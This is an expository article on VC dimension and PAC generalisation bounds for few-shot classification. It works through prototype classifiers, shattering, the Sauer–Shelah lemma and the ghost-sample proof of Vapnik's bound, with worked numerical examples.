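# VC Dimension and PAC Generalisation Bounds for Few-Shot Classification

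## Few-shot episodes and the error that matters

Few-shot classification is the problem of sorting inputs into classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each class, typically between one and twenty according to IEEE's overview *Few shot learning*. This is too little data to train a modern neural network from scratch, so practitioners bring in knowledge from elsewhere, most often a network already trained on a large collection of other images. This helps a great deal in practice, but it doesn't establish how often a classifier built from ten photographs will be wrong on new ones.

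Generalisation bounds are theorems that limit how much worse a classifier can do on new inputs than on the examples it learned from. The best-known ones combine PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning with the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce. These bounds tighten as the number of examples grows, so few-shot classification is about the hardest case for them.

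### One episode

Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs in photographs, given five labelled pictures of each. Researchers call a small task like this an episode. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. They trained a network on many such tasks, and for each one they drew a few classes (cats and dogs in their example), some labelled pictures of those classes, and further pictures for the network to classify.

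The ten labelled photographs are the support set. Other photographs of cats and dogs, not used to build the classifier, form the query set. The number of classes, or ways, is N, and the number of support examples per class, or shots, is k. This is a 2-way 5-shot episode with n = N × k = 10 support examples. Published benchmarks mostly use five classes, where guessing is right 20% of the time, compared with 50% for two classes. The classical theory is simplest for two classes.

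An embedding, usually a trained neural network, turns each picture into a vector, or list of numbers, and the classifier works on these vectors instead of the pixels. Pictures with similar content should have vectors that are close together. The encoder in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) is a typical current choice. It maps every image to 384 numbers, was trained on the large ImageNet collection, and stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change when the new classes arrive. This matters for the theory because the ten support photographs then determine only a small classifier on top of the embedding, and none of the millions of weights underneath.

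The small classifier that will serve as the running example is the prototype classifier of Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Write φ(x) for the embedding of picture x. For each class j, average the embeddings of its k support pictures, $S_j$, to get the prototype:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in S_j} \phi(x)$$

Then give a new picture the label of the nearest prototype:

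$$h_S(x) = \arg\min_j \|\phi(x) - c_j\|^2$$

The subscript S in $h_S$ is a reminder that a different support set would have produced a different classifier.

As a made-up example, suppose the embedding represents each picture as two numbers. The cats are at (1,2), (2,1), (3,2), (2,3) and (2,2), and the dogs are at (6,5), (6,6), (5,6), (5,5) and (3,3). The cat prototype is then (2,2) and the dog prototype is (5,5). A query picture at (3,2) has squared distance 1 to the cat prototype and 13 to the dog prototype, so the classifier labels it "cat". The boundary is the straight line halfway between the two prototypes, where the coordinates add up to 7.

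### Training error, true error and the gap

The dog at (3,3) lies on the wrong side of that line, so the classifier mislabels one of its ten support examples. Its training error, the share of support examples it mislabels, is 10%.

The user cares about the true error, the probability that the classifier mislabels a new picture from the same source, with cats and dogs equally likely. Nobody can observe it directly, because it covers all the pictures the source could supply. If it is 18% here, the gap, true error minus training error, is 8 percentage points. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap, or on the true error itself, computed from things the user knows.

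If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the support set, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true error. The training error can be too high or too low on a particular support set, but on average it equals the true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set this as an exercise in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). The result doesn't apply to the prototype classifier, which is built from the support set.

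In the extreme case of one shot per class, each support picture is its own prototype, because the average of a single embedding is that embedding. Its distance to its own class's prototype is zero, and its distance to the other prototype is greater than zero unless the two pictures have identical embeddings, so the training error is always 0%. This is little evidence that the classifier will be accurate on new pictures. If we assigned cat photographs to class A or class B by coin toss, no classifier could do better than 50% on new photographs. A 1-shot prototype classifier would still have zero training error, so the gap between its training and test error would be 50 points.

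More shots weaken the effect without removing it. Each support picture contributes one k-th of its own prototype and so pulls the prototype towards itself. If $c'$ is the average of the other k − 1 pictures of the class, a line of algebra gives

$$\phi(x) - c_j = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\bigl(\phi(x) - c'\bigr)$$

so the squared distance that decides the label is smaller than an honest comparison would make it, by the factor ((k − 1)/k)². That factor is 0 at one shot, 0.64 at five and about 0.90 at twenty.

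In a space with many dimensions, even a 10% discount can remove every training error. Suppose the embeddings of the coin-toss classes form a round Gaussian cloud in 384 dimensions. At five shots, a support picture is closer to its own prototype than to the other one by a margin of about six standard deviations, so the training error is zero for practically every support set. At twenty shots the margin is still about three standard deviations, and more than nine support sets in ten would show no training errors. The true error is 50% in both cases. The effect is smaller for real embeddings, which vary mostly along far fewer than 384 directions, and real classes differ from each other. But zero training error on the support set is weak evidence of a low true error at any few-shot size.

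### Three errors that share a name

"The error of a 5-shot classifier" can mean three different things, and much confusion about few-shot guarantees comes from sliding between them.

The *episode error* is the true error of the classifier built from a given support set, $\mathrm{err}_{true}(h_S)$. The *task average* keeps the classes fixed and averages the episode error over all the support sets the user might have drawn, $\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{err}_{true}(h_S)]$. The *benchmark average* also averages over tasks, so the classes vary too. The statistics paper *Cross-validation* (2021) distinguishes the first two for fitted models in general, treating the error of a given model as a random quantity that depends on the training data, and its expectation over training sets as a different target.

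Research papers nearly always report the benchmark average. Snell and colleagues give an accuracy of 68.20% ± 0.66 for 5-way 5-shot episodes on miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. They averaged over 600 episodes. The ±0.66 describes how precisely they know that average, and it is no guide to how far a single episode may stray from it. (Even as a statement about the average it is generous, since the usual method reuses the same images across episodes and, as Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out, accounts for the randomness of the sampler but not of the data.)

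Whether this matters depends on the use. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) contrasts recommender systems with medicine. In a recommender system, every user is an episode, and serving a few users badly is tolerable. In medicine, an episode might be the detection of one disease, and a bad classifier means systematic misdiagnosis, so a hospital needs to know the episode error.

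*Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon, 2020) reports accuracies from 55.6% to 98% across 10,000 5-way 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet, using logistic regression on top of a frozen network. The standard deviation was 5.85 points over random tasks, but 2.02 points when the five classes were fixed and only the support and test images were redrawn. Some of that remaining variation is measurement noise, because each classifier was tested on 250 images, which at 85% accuracy produces a standard deviation of roughly two points by itself. So for an ordinary random draw at five shots, the choice of classes seems to matter much more than the choice of images.

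An unlucky support set can make accuracy far lower than average. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) started from a random support set for each task and replaced one picture at a time with whichever of 400 candidates per class most reduced accuracy on separate test pictures. They made three passes through the set. Prototype classifiers on miniImageNet, again with five classes and five shots, averaged 70.6% accuracy on random support sets, 9.5% on the worst sets the search found and 85.3% on the best. Random guessing would average 20%. The pictures were unaltered, correctly labelled photographs, and most looked representative of their class.

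These figures are consistent with the small spread that Bontonou and colleagues measured. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to pick five pictures from each of five classes of 400, and a search that uses the test pictures can find support sets that a random draw would essentially never produce. The figures do rule out any guarantee that covers every possible support set, so a guarantee for randomly drawn data has to allow some probability of failure.

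### What "probably approximately correct" promises

PAC learning makes that room explicit with two numbers. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest true error the user will accept. The confidence parameter δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. The promise is

$$\Pr_S\bigl[\mathrm{err}_{true}(h_S) \le \varepsilon\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

"Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

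The probability is over the draw of the support set only. The classes are fixed, and the true error already averages over query pictures. Suppose ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and a thousand people each draw their own five cats and five dogs from the same source. On average, at least 950 of them get a classifier whose true error is at most 20%. The rest may have classifiers of any quality, including ones as bad as those Agarwal and colleagues found, and nobody can tell from the guarantee which group they are in.

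A PAC guarantee therefore bounds the episode error, with a stated allowance for bad draws. Because no error exceeds 100%, it also limits the task average over support sets to at most ε + δ, or 25% with these numbers. A task average gives a much looser limit on the episode error. If we know only that the task average is 10%, up to one support set in five could still produce a classifier that is wrong half the time. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019) uses both kinds of statement, which are not interchangeable. Its own theorem bounds the expected accuracy over random classes and random support sets, which is a benchmark average, whereas the classical VC inequality it quotes next concerns the gap of the classifier from a single episode.

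The framework goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which required a learning procedure to succeed for any distribution of the examples, run in a polynomial number of steps, and keep both its failure probability and its error below 1/h for any h the user picks. Valiant noted that using one parameter for both was a convenience, and later authors split it into ε and δ. Valiant also assumed that the family of candidate rules contains a correct one. When it may not, the modern definition requires only that the error be within ε of the best candidate's.

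An older result makes such guarantees provable for infinite families. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) worked out when the observed frequencies of a whole class of events, all measured on the same sample, approach their probabilities together. In an episode, each candidate classifier defines one event, that it mislabels the picture. The frequency of this event in the support set is the classifier's training error, and its probability is the true error. If the two are close for every candidate at once, they are close for whichever one the learner chooses using the support set.

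## VC dimension: counting the labellings a family can produce

A line in the plane can have any position and direction, so infinitely many lines are candidates for separating the cats from the dogs. A bound on the gap between training error and true error must hold for all of them at once. Many of these lines give the same labels to the ten support pictures, because shifting a line slightly usually moves no picture to the other side and so leaves the training error unchanged. Ten pictures with two possible labels each allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings, however large the family is. In the classical bound, the number of labellings the family can produce replaces the number of classifiers, and the VC dimension limits how fast that number grows as pictures are added.

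### Shattering

A family of two-class classifiers *shatters* a set of m points if, for each of the $2^m$ ways to label the points, some classifier in the family gives exactly those labels. The family's VC dimension D is the size of the largest set it shatters. If it shatters sets of every size, D is infinite.

The order of the quantifiers matters. "D = 3" combines two claims:

- There is *some* set of three points such that, for every labelling of it, some classifier in the family produces that labelling.
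- For *every* set of four points, there is some labelling that no classifier in the family produces.

The VC dimension D can be understood through a game in which one player places the points, an opponent labels them, and the first player looks for a classifier in the family that matches the labels. The first player can choose any placement but can't move the points after seeing the labels. To show that D is at least 3, it is enough to find one placement of three points for which the first player can match every labelling, even if other placements fail. To show that D is less than 4, we must show that every placement of four points has a labelling the first player can't match, which Mohri calls "typically more difficult" in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*. Larger sets need no separate check, because a family that shattered five points would also shatter any four of them.

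### Thresholds, intervals and lines

The simplest useful family is the set of thresholds on a line, which label a number "cat" if it is at least some cutoff a and "dog" otherwise. A threshold can give a single point either label. With two points, no threshold can label the smaller "cat" and the larger "dog", so D = 1.

An interval labels a number "cat" if the number falls between its endpoints. Given two points, we can choose an interval that contains both, either one alone, or neither. With three points, no interval contains the outer two but not the middle one, so the VC dimension is D = 2.

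Lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle. If all three labels agree, a line that passes to one side of the triangle produces the labelling. Otherwise one point's label differs from the other two, and a line can separate that point from them. Three points in a row would fail, since no line separates the middle one from the outer two, but one placement that works is enough to show that the VC dimension is at least three.

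For any four points, there is a labelling that no line can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, label it "dog" and the others "cat". Any line with all three cats on one side also has the dog on that side. If the four points are instead the corners of a quadrilateral with no dent, label one pair of opposite corners "dog" and the other pair "cat". The diagonals cross, and the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line. For example, four of the cats from the made-up episode form such a quadrilateral, where the segment from (1,2) to (3,2) crosses the segment from (2,1) to (2,3) at (2,2). So D = 3.

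### Halfspaces in d dimensions

Embeddings have far more than two coordinates, so we need the general case of d coordinates. A halfspace classifier labels a point x "cat" if $w \cdot x + b \ge 0$ and "dog" otherwise, where w is a vector of d weights and b is the offset. The family of all such classifiers has VC dimension d + 1.

To prove the lower bound, Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, uses the origin and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Each desired label $y_i$ is +1 for cat or −1 for dog, and $y_0$ is the label of the origin. The classifier has $b = y_0/2$ and $w_i = y_i$. At the origin it computes $y_0/2$, which has the right sign. At the i-th of the other points it computes $y_i + y_0/2$, which has the same sign as $y_i$ because $y_0/2$ is smaller in magnitude. The family can therefore produce every labelling of these d + 1 points.

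The upper half rests on Radon's theorem: any d + 2 points in d dimensions split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. To prove the theorem, look for numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{d+2}$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 0$$

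The first condition is d equations, one per coordinate, and the second adds one more. With d + 2 unknowns and only d + 1 equations, all with zero on the right-hand side, a non-zero solution always exists. Since the α's add up to zero, some are positive and some negative. Put the points with positive α in group P and those with negative α in group Q, and let A be the sum of the positive ones. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by A gives

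$$r = \sum_{i \in P} \frac{\alpha_i}{A}\, x_i = \sum_{i \in Q} \frac{|\alpha_i|}{A}\, x_i$$

So r is a weighted average of the points in P and also of the points in Q.

Suppose some halfspace labels the points in P "cat" and those in Q "dog". Then $w \cdot x + b$ is at least zero at every point of P, and so at their average r. It is below zero at every point of Q, so it is also below zero at r. This is a contradiction, so no halfspace produces this labelling. The argument works for any d + 2 points, so D is exactly d + 1. It also covers points exactly on the boundary. Sutherland points out that the proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* omits this case for boundaries through the origin.

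The "+ 1" comes from the offset. Linear classifiers without an offset have boundaries that all pass through the origin, and *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives D = d for them.

An embedding of 384 numbers therefore gives D = 385, unless the embeddings all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension, in which case the dimension of that subspace is the d that counts. (A low-dimensional but curved surface needn't help, because it can bend through all 384 directions.)

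Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* that a halfspace can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points are in a degenerate position such as three on a line. A perfect fit to so few points therefore carries no information without a further assumption, such as a wide margin between the classes. This applies to ten support embeddings in 384 dimensions, since ten is far below d + 1 = 385.

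### The growth function

The VC dimension D is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. The growth function Γ(n) is the largest number of labellings that the family can produce on any n points. It equals $2^n$ up to n = D and is smaller after that. For thresholds it is n + 1, because only the position of the cut among the sorted points matters.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972, limits the growth function of any family with VC dimension D:

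$$\Gamma(n) \le \sum_{i=0}^{D} \binom{n}{i}$$

For D = 3 and n = 10 the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, compared with 1,024 possible labellings. So on any ten points, there are at least 848 labellings that no classifier in the family can produce.

Sutherland derives the lemma from Alain Pajor's result that a family produces at most as many labellings of a finite set of points as there are subsets of those points that it shatters, including the empty subset, which every family shatters. No shattered subset has more than D points, and the sum above counts the subsets of size at most D, so the lemma follows.

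Pajor's result has a short proof by induction on the number of labellings. If there is only one labelling, the family shatters the empty subset, which is enough. If there are more, some point x receives both labels, and we can split the family into the classifiers that call x "cat" and those that call it "dog". The two halves have no labellings in common, so the total is the sum of their counts, and by induction each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. None of these subsets contains x, because x has only one label within each half. If both halves shatter a subset T, the sum counts T twice, but the whole family then shatters both T and T with x added, which accounts for the two counts.

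The lemma holds for every family with a given D, so it can overstate the count for a particular one. For lines in the plane, we can count the labellings exactly by exchanging the roles of points and classifiers, an idea from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper. Each line becomes a point with coordinates $(w_1, w_2, b)$, and each support picture becomes a plane through the origin. Crossing that plane flips the picture's label. Classifiers in the same region therefore label every picture alike, and the number of labellings equals the number of regions. With n pictures, the planes cut the space into at most n² − n + 2 regions.

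| Support points n (two classes) | All labellings, 2ⁿ | Sauer–Shelah limit for D = 3 | Exact maximum for lines in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 shot) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 (5 shots) | 1,024 | 176 | 92 |
| 40 (20 shots) | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 10,701 | 1,562 |

The family of lines can produce every possible labelling when n is no larger than D, as at two points, but at forty points it can produce at most about one in 700 million of them. With D = 385, the growth function is still $2^n$ at forty points, so the last two columns would match the first column of counts.

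Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a rougher version of the lemma, in which the growth function either equals $2^n$ for every n or is at most $n^{D+1} + 1$. This rules out growth in between, such as about $2^{\sqrt n}$ labellings for every n. But for D = 3 and n = 10 the limit is 10,001, which is more than the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible labellings. Textbooks often replace the Sauer–Shelah sum with the simpler $(en/D)^D$, where e ≈ 2.718, which gives 744 for the same case, more than four times the sum. These simpler limits make little difference with thousands of examples, but they loosen the bound a lot with ten.

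### VC dimension is not the number of parameters

In the examples so far, D equals the number of adjustable values, which is one for a threshold, two for an interval, and d + 1 for a halfspace. Hardt and Recht note that D tends to grow with the number of parameters in many families. However, D can be larger or smaller than the number of parameters. Mohri gives D = 2p + 1 for convex polygons with p corners, so triangles, which take six coordinates to specify, have D = 7. A threshold written as "x is at least a + b + c" has three parameters but D = 1.

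The extreme case is the family that labels x positive when sin(ωx) is above zero. It has one parameter, ω, and infinite D. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a teaching page from a French computer science laboratory, contains an explicit construction. Place the points at $x_j = 2\pi \cdot 10^{-j}$ for j = 1 to m. For any choice of labels, set

$$\omega = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i:\, y_i = -1} 10^i\Bigr)$$

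Suppose there are three points and we want the labels plus, minus, plus. Only the second is negative, so ω = (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. The values of $\omega x_j$ are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive.

It works in general because

$$\omega x_j = \pi\Bigl(10^{-j} + \sum_{i:\, y_i = -1} 10^{i-j}\Bigr)$$

Terms with i > j add multiples of 10π, which leave the sine unchanged. The term with i = j is present only if $x_j$ should be labelled negative, and it adds π, which flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to a positive amount smaller than π/9, which makes the sine nonzero without flipping its sign again.

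Infinite D requires only one shattered set of each size. Mohri overstates the result in claiming that the sine family shatters *any* finite set. The family can't make both −1 and 1 positive, because each sine has opposite signs at those points unless it is zero at both.

The construction also needs unlimited precision, because ω has about as many digits as there are points. A computer that stores ω in 32 bits has at most $2^{32}$ classifiers, which can't shatter more than 32 points. The same reasoning gives D ≤ log₂ of the number of classifiers for any finite family. D can be much smaller than this limit. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of thresholds on the numbers 1 to k, where the family grows with k but D stays at 1.

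The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which stores labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one, also has infinite D. LORIA's argument is that each stored example is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule can produce any labelling of any set of distinct points by storing those points with those labels. The rule can still be a good classifier, but the family is too rich for a PAC guarantee covering every possible source of data. For any number m of examples, a family with infinite D shatters some set of 2m points, so the labels of the m points the learner has seen don't restrict the labels the family can give the rest.

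The nearest-neighbour family has infinite VC dimension D because the number of stored examples can grow without limit. A two-class, one-shot episode stores only two examples. Each prototype is then a single embedding, so the nearest-neighbour rule is the same as the prototype classifier, whose family has finite D.

### Two prototypes make a halfspace

To find the VC dimension of the prototype classifier, write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the cat and dog prototypes and z for the embedding of a new picture. The rule answers "cat" if $\|z - c_1\|^2 < \|z - c_2\|^2$. Expanding both sides, the term $\|z\|^2$ cancels, and what remains is

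$$2(c_1 - c_2) \cdot z > \|c_1\|^2 - \|c_2\|^2$$

This is a halfspace whose boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the prototypes. In the cat and dog example, the boundary was the line where the coordinates add up to 7.

Every halfspace also comes from some pair of prototypes. Let the halfspace be $a \cdot z > t$, with $a$ not zero, and let $p$ be any point on its boundary, so that $a \cdot p = t$. Placing the cat prototype at $p + a$ and the dog prototype at $p - a$ gives $c_1 - c_2 = 2a$ and $\|c_1\|^2 - \|c_2\|^2 = 4\,a \cdot p = 4t$. The rule is then $4\,a \cdot z > 4t$, which is the original halfspace. Many pairs give the same boundary. Prototypes at (2,2) and (5,5), at (3,3) and (4,4), or at (0,3) and (4,7) all produce the line where the coordinates add up to 7.

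If the prototypes can be anywhere, the two-class prototype rule can produce any halfspace, so D = d + 1. In a real episode, each prototype is the average of k embeddings that the network can output, which may exclude some positions. That can only make the family smaller, so d + 1 is still an upper bound. The bound doesn't depend on k, because averaging more pictures changes which halfspace the rule picks but doesn't enlarge the family of possible halfspaces. Logistic regression on the same frozen embedding also produces a halfspace, so the same D applies to it.

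The two methods can still pick different boundaries from the same support set. In the cat and dog example, the prototype classifier mislabels the dog at (3,3), although the line where the coordinates add up to 5.5 separates all ten pictures correctly. The prototype classifier averages each class's examples instead of searching for the boundary with the fewest training errors. A bound that holds for every halfspace at once still covers the prototype classifier.

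## The classical bound on the gap

The bound must hold for whichever halfspace the learner selects using the support set. The derivation starts with a single classifier that doesn't depend on the support set and extends the result first to a finite family, then to an infinite one.

### One classifier, chosen before the data

Suppose someone made a cat-and-dog classifier h before anybody took the ten support pictures. If the pictures are independent draws from the source, each one is a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "mistake" with probability equal to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the share of mistakes in n tosses can fall below that probability:

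$$\Pr\bigl[\mathrm{err}_{true}(h) - \mathrm{err}_{train}(h) \ge \varepsilon\bigr] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To prove it, let $Z_i$ be the true error minus 1 if h mislabels picture i, and the true error itself if h gets it right. Each $Z_i$ averages zero, and the gap is the mean of the n values. For any λ > 0, the gap is at least ε exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum Z_i}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its average divided by that level, so

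$$\Pr[\text{gap} \ge \varepsilon] \le e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda \sum Z_i}\bigr] = e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda Z_i}\bigr]$$

The equality uses independence, which makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, a bound that holds for any quantity that averages zero and stays within an interval of length one. Choosing λ = 4ε minimises the resulting bound and gives the inequality.

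Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε turns this into a PAC statement. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

### Why this fails for a classifier chosen from the data

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed classifier and a randomly drawn support set. For each classifier, a small fraction of support sets are misleading, and these sets differ from one classifier to another. A learner that uses the support set to choose a classifier may therefore choose one for which that set is misleading.

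The extreme case is a classifier that gives each of the ten support pictures its correct label and every other picture the wrong one. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi use it in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* to show that the gap can be 100 points if the family contains every possible classifier. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because we can only pick that classifier after seeing the pictures. If we had fixed it in advance, it would almost certainly have mislabelled all ten.

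Selecting for low training error also makes that error misleading in less contrived families. Suppose a thousand classifiers each label pictures by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten support pictures right, and the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If one does, a learner that picks the lowest training error will choose a classifier with 0% training error and 50% true error.

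### A finite family and the union bound

To cover the learner's choice, we can ask for a support set that misleads none of the candidates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound. With N classifiers in the family, the chance that any of them has a gap of ε or more is therefore at most $N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Solving for ε again, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the family satisfies

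$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This bound holds for all N classifiers at once, so it holds for the one the learner selects, regardless of how it selects. Allowing the learner to choose among N classifiers adds the term ln N to the numerator. This term grows slowly. Going from one classifier to a thousand adds 6.9, and going from a thousand to a million adds another 6.9.

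For lines in the plane, N is infinite and the bound is useless. The union bound is very loose here. As Bloch (2020) explains in *Introduction to VC dimension*, the sum is accurate only if no two of the events overlap much, and two nearly identical lines have large gaps on nearly the same support sets, so the sum counts almost the same event many times.

We can't directly replace N with the number of labellings, even though lines can label ten pictures in at most 92 ways. Two lines that label all ten support pictures the same way have the same training error, but they can label other pictures differently, so their true errors can differ. We also can't pick one line to represent each labelling and apply Hoeffding's inequality to it, because we would be picking it after seeing the support set.

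### The ghost sample

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by replacing the true error with the average error on a second set S′ of n labelled pictures, drawn from the same source as the support set S and independent of it. S′ is usually called the ghost sample because it exists only in the proof. After this replacement, only the 2n pictures in S and S′ matter.

**From the true error to the ghost error.** Suppose that on the support set S, some classifier has a gap larger than ε. Take one such classifier. Since S alone determined the choice, the classifier is fixed as far as the ghost sample is concerned, and its error on S′ will probably be close to its true error. Chebyshev's inequality makes this precise. The variance of the ghost error is at most 1/(4n), so the ghost error is ε/2 or more away from the true error with probability at most 1/(nε²). This is at most one half if nε² ≥ 2.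 So at least half the time, the ghost error exceeds the training error by more than ε/2, and

$$\Pr_S\bigl[\text{some } h \text{ has gap} > \varepsilon\bigr] \le 2\,\Pr_{S,S'}\bigl[\text{some } h \text{ has } \mathrm{err}_{S'}(h) - \mathrm{err}_{S}(h) > \varepsilon/2\bigr]$$

The condition nε² ≥ 2 costs nothing, because the final bound on the probability is above 1 whenever it fails.

We can draw 2n pictures and then split them at random into the support set S and an equally large set S′. This gives the same probabilities as drawing S and S′ separately, because the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, so every split is equally likely.

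Once the pool is fixed, the family can label it in at most Γ(2n) ways. Two classifiers that give the pool the same labels have the same error on each half for every deal, so we need only one representative per labelling. We choose the representatives after seeing the pool but before the deal, which is the only randomness left. Each one therefore counts as a classifier chosen before the data, and we can apply the union bound to this finite set. For ten support pictures and lines in the plane, the pool has twenty pictures and at most 382 labellings.

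A representative makes a fixed number of mistakes on the pool, and we want to bound the chance that a random split puts far more of them in the ghost half than in the support half. If it makes six mistakes among twenty pictures, all six land in the ghost half in about one of every 185 splits. For the general case, we pair each support picture with a ghost picture and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether they swap places. The difference between the ghost and support error rates is then an average of n independent terms, each between −1 and 1 with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this difference exceeds ε/2 is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$.

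Multiplying by the number of labellings and by the 2 from the ghost step, and doubling once more to cover gaps in either direction, gives the inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis:

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{some } h \text{ has } |\text{gap}| > \varepsilon\bigr] \le 4\,\Gamma(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$$

For a family with finite D, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits Γ(2n) to a polynomial in n. The exponential factor shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so the probability goes to zero as n grows. If the family could label every pool in all $2^{2n}$ ways, the right-hand side would grow without limit for any ε up to 1. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (2026) uses the same technique, combining a ghost sample with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, to bound the error of combinations of many weak classifiers.

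### Vapnik's form of the bound

Solving this inequality for ε gives a gap of at most $\sqrt{8(\ln\Gamma(2n) + \ln(4/\delta))/n}$. The factor 8 comes from two simple but loose steps.

The ghost-sample step replaces ε with ε/2, which reduces ε² by a factor of 4. The number of mistakes on the ghost sample is binomial, and the median of a binomial is within one of its mean. So with probability at least 1/2, the ghost error is no more than 1/n below the true error, and we can use ε − 1/n instead of ε/2.

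The other loose step was the swapping. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst pairing, in which every pair contains exactly one mistake. If we shuffle the whole pool instead, only about half the pairs do on average, so the difference between the halves has about half the variance. This saves the remaining factor of 2.

Replacing ln Γ(2n) with D(ln(2n/D) + 1), its limit from the Sauer–Shelah lemma, gives the form that Vapnik (1999) states in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family satisfies

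$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{D\left(\ln\frac{2n}{D} + 1\right) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, include an extra 1/n term from the ghost-sample step on the right-hand side of the bound. The most often quoted version omits this term, so it is slightly smaller.

The term $D(\ln(2n/D) + 1)$ accounts for using the data to choose the classifier. It replaces the $\ln N$ in the bound for a finite family and is roughly proportional to $D$. The $2n$ inside the logarithm is the combined size of the support set and the ghost sample.

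The term ln(4/δ) grows as the required confidence 1 − δ increases. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only 2.3 to the numerator for any family, so requiring high confidence loosens the bound much less than using a rich family.

Both terms are divided by n, the total number of support examples, which is 2k with two classes. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes a little more than four times as many examples.

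### The condition that 2n is at least D

The limit on ln Γ(2n) holds only if the pool has at least D pictures. For smaller pool sizes, the family can label some pools in all $2^{2n}$ ways, so ln Γ(2n) = 2n ln 2. Dividing this by n gives about 1.39, so the bound on the gap exceeds 100 percentage points.

The formula's output does not always reveal this. With D = 385 and n = 10, the quantity under the square root is negative, so the problem is obvious. With D = 385, n = 75 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a plausible but false bound of 59 points. Suppose the source produces only 385 different pictures, all equally likely, and the family shatters them. A learner can then choose a classifier that is right on the pictures in its support set and wrong on all the others. A support set of 75 leaves out at least 310 of the 385 pictures, so the true error is at least 80% while the training error is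 zero.

### No assumption about the distribution or the algorithm

The proof does not depend on the shape of the source, so the bound holds whether the pictures form tidy clusters or overlap heavily, and even if some of the labels are wrong. This is because Γ(2n) is the maximum number of labellings over all possible pools. Bousquet and colleagues show that the average number of labellings, over pools from the actual source, can replace this maximum. That version is never worse, but computing the average requires knowing the source.

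The proof also makes no assumption about how the classifier is chosen, so the bound holds even if a user tries both the prototype classifier and logistic regression and keeps the one that looks better.

If the learner does minimise training error, the bound implies something more. Let h* be the classifier in the family with the lowest true error, assuming there is one, and let B be Vapnik's bound on the gap. The learner's true error is at most its training error plus B. Its training error is no higher than that of h*, because it picked the minimum. And h* doesn't depend on the support set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. Hence, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

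$$\mathrm{err}_{true}(h_S) \le \mathrm{err}_{true}(h^*) + B + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the modern PAC guarantee, which theorists call agnostic. It doesn't cover the prototype classifier, which doesn't minimise training error.

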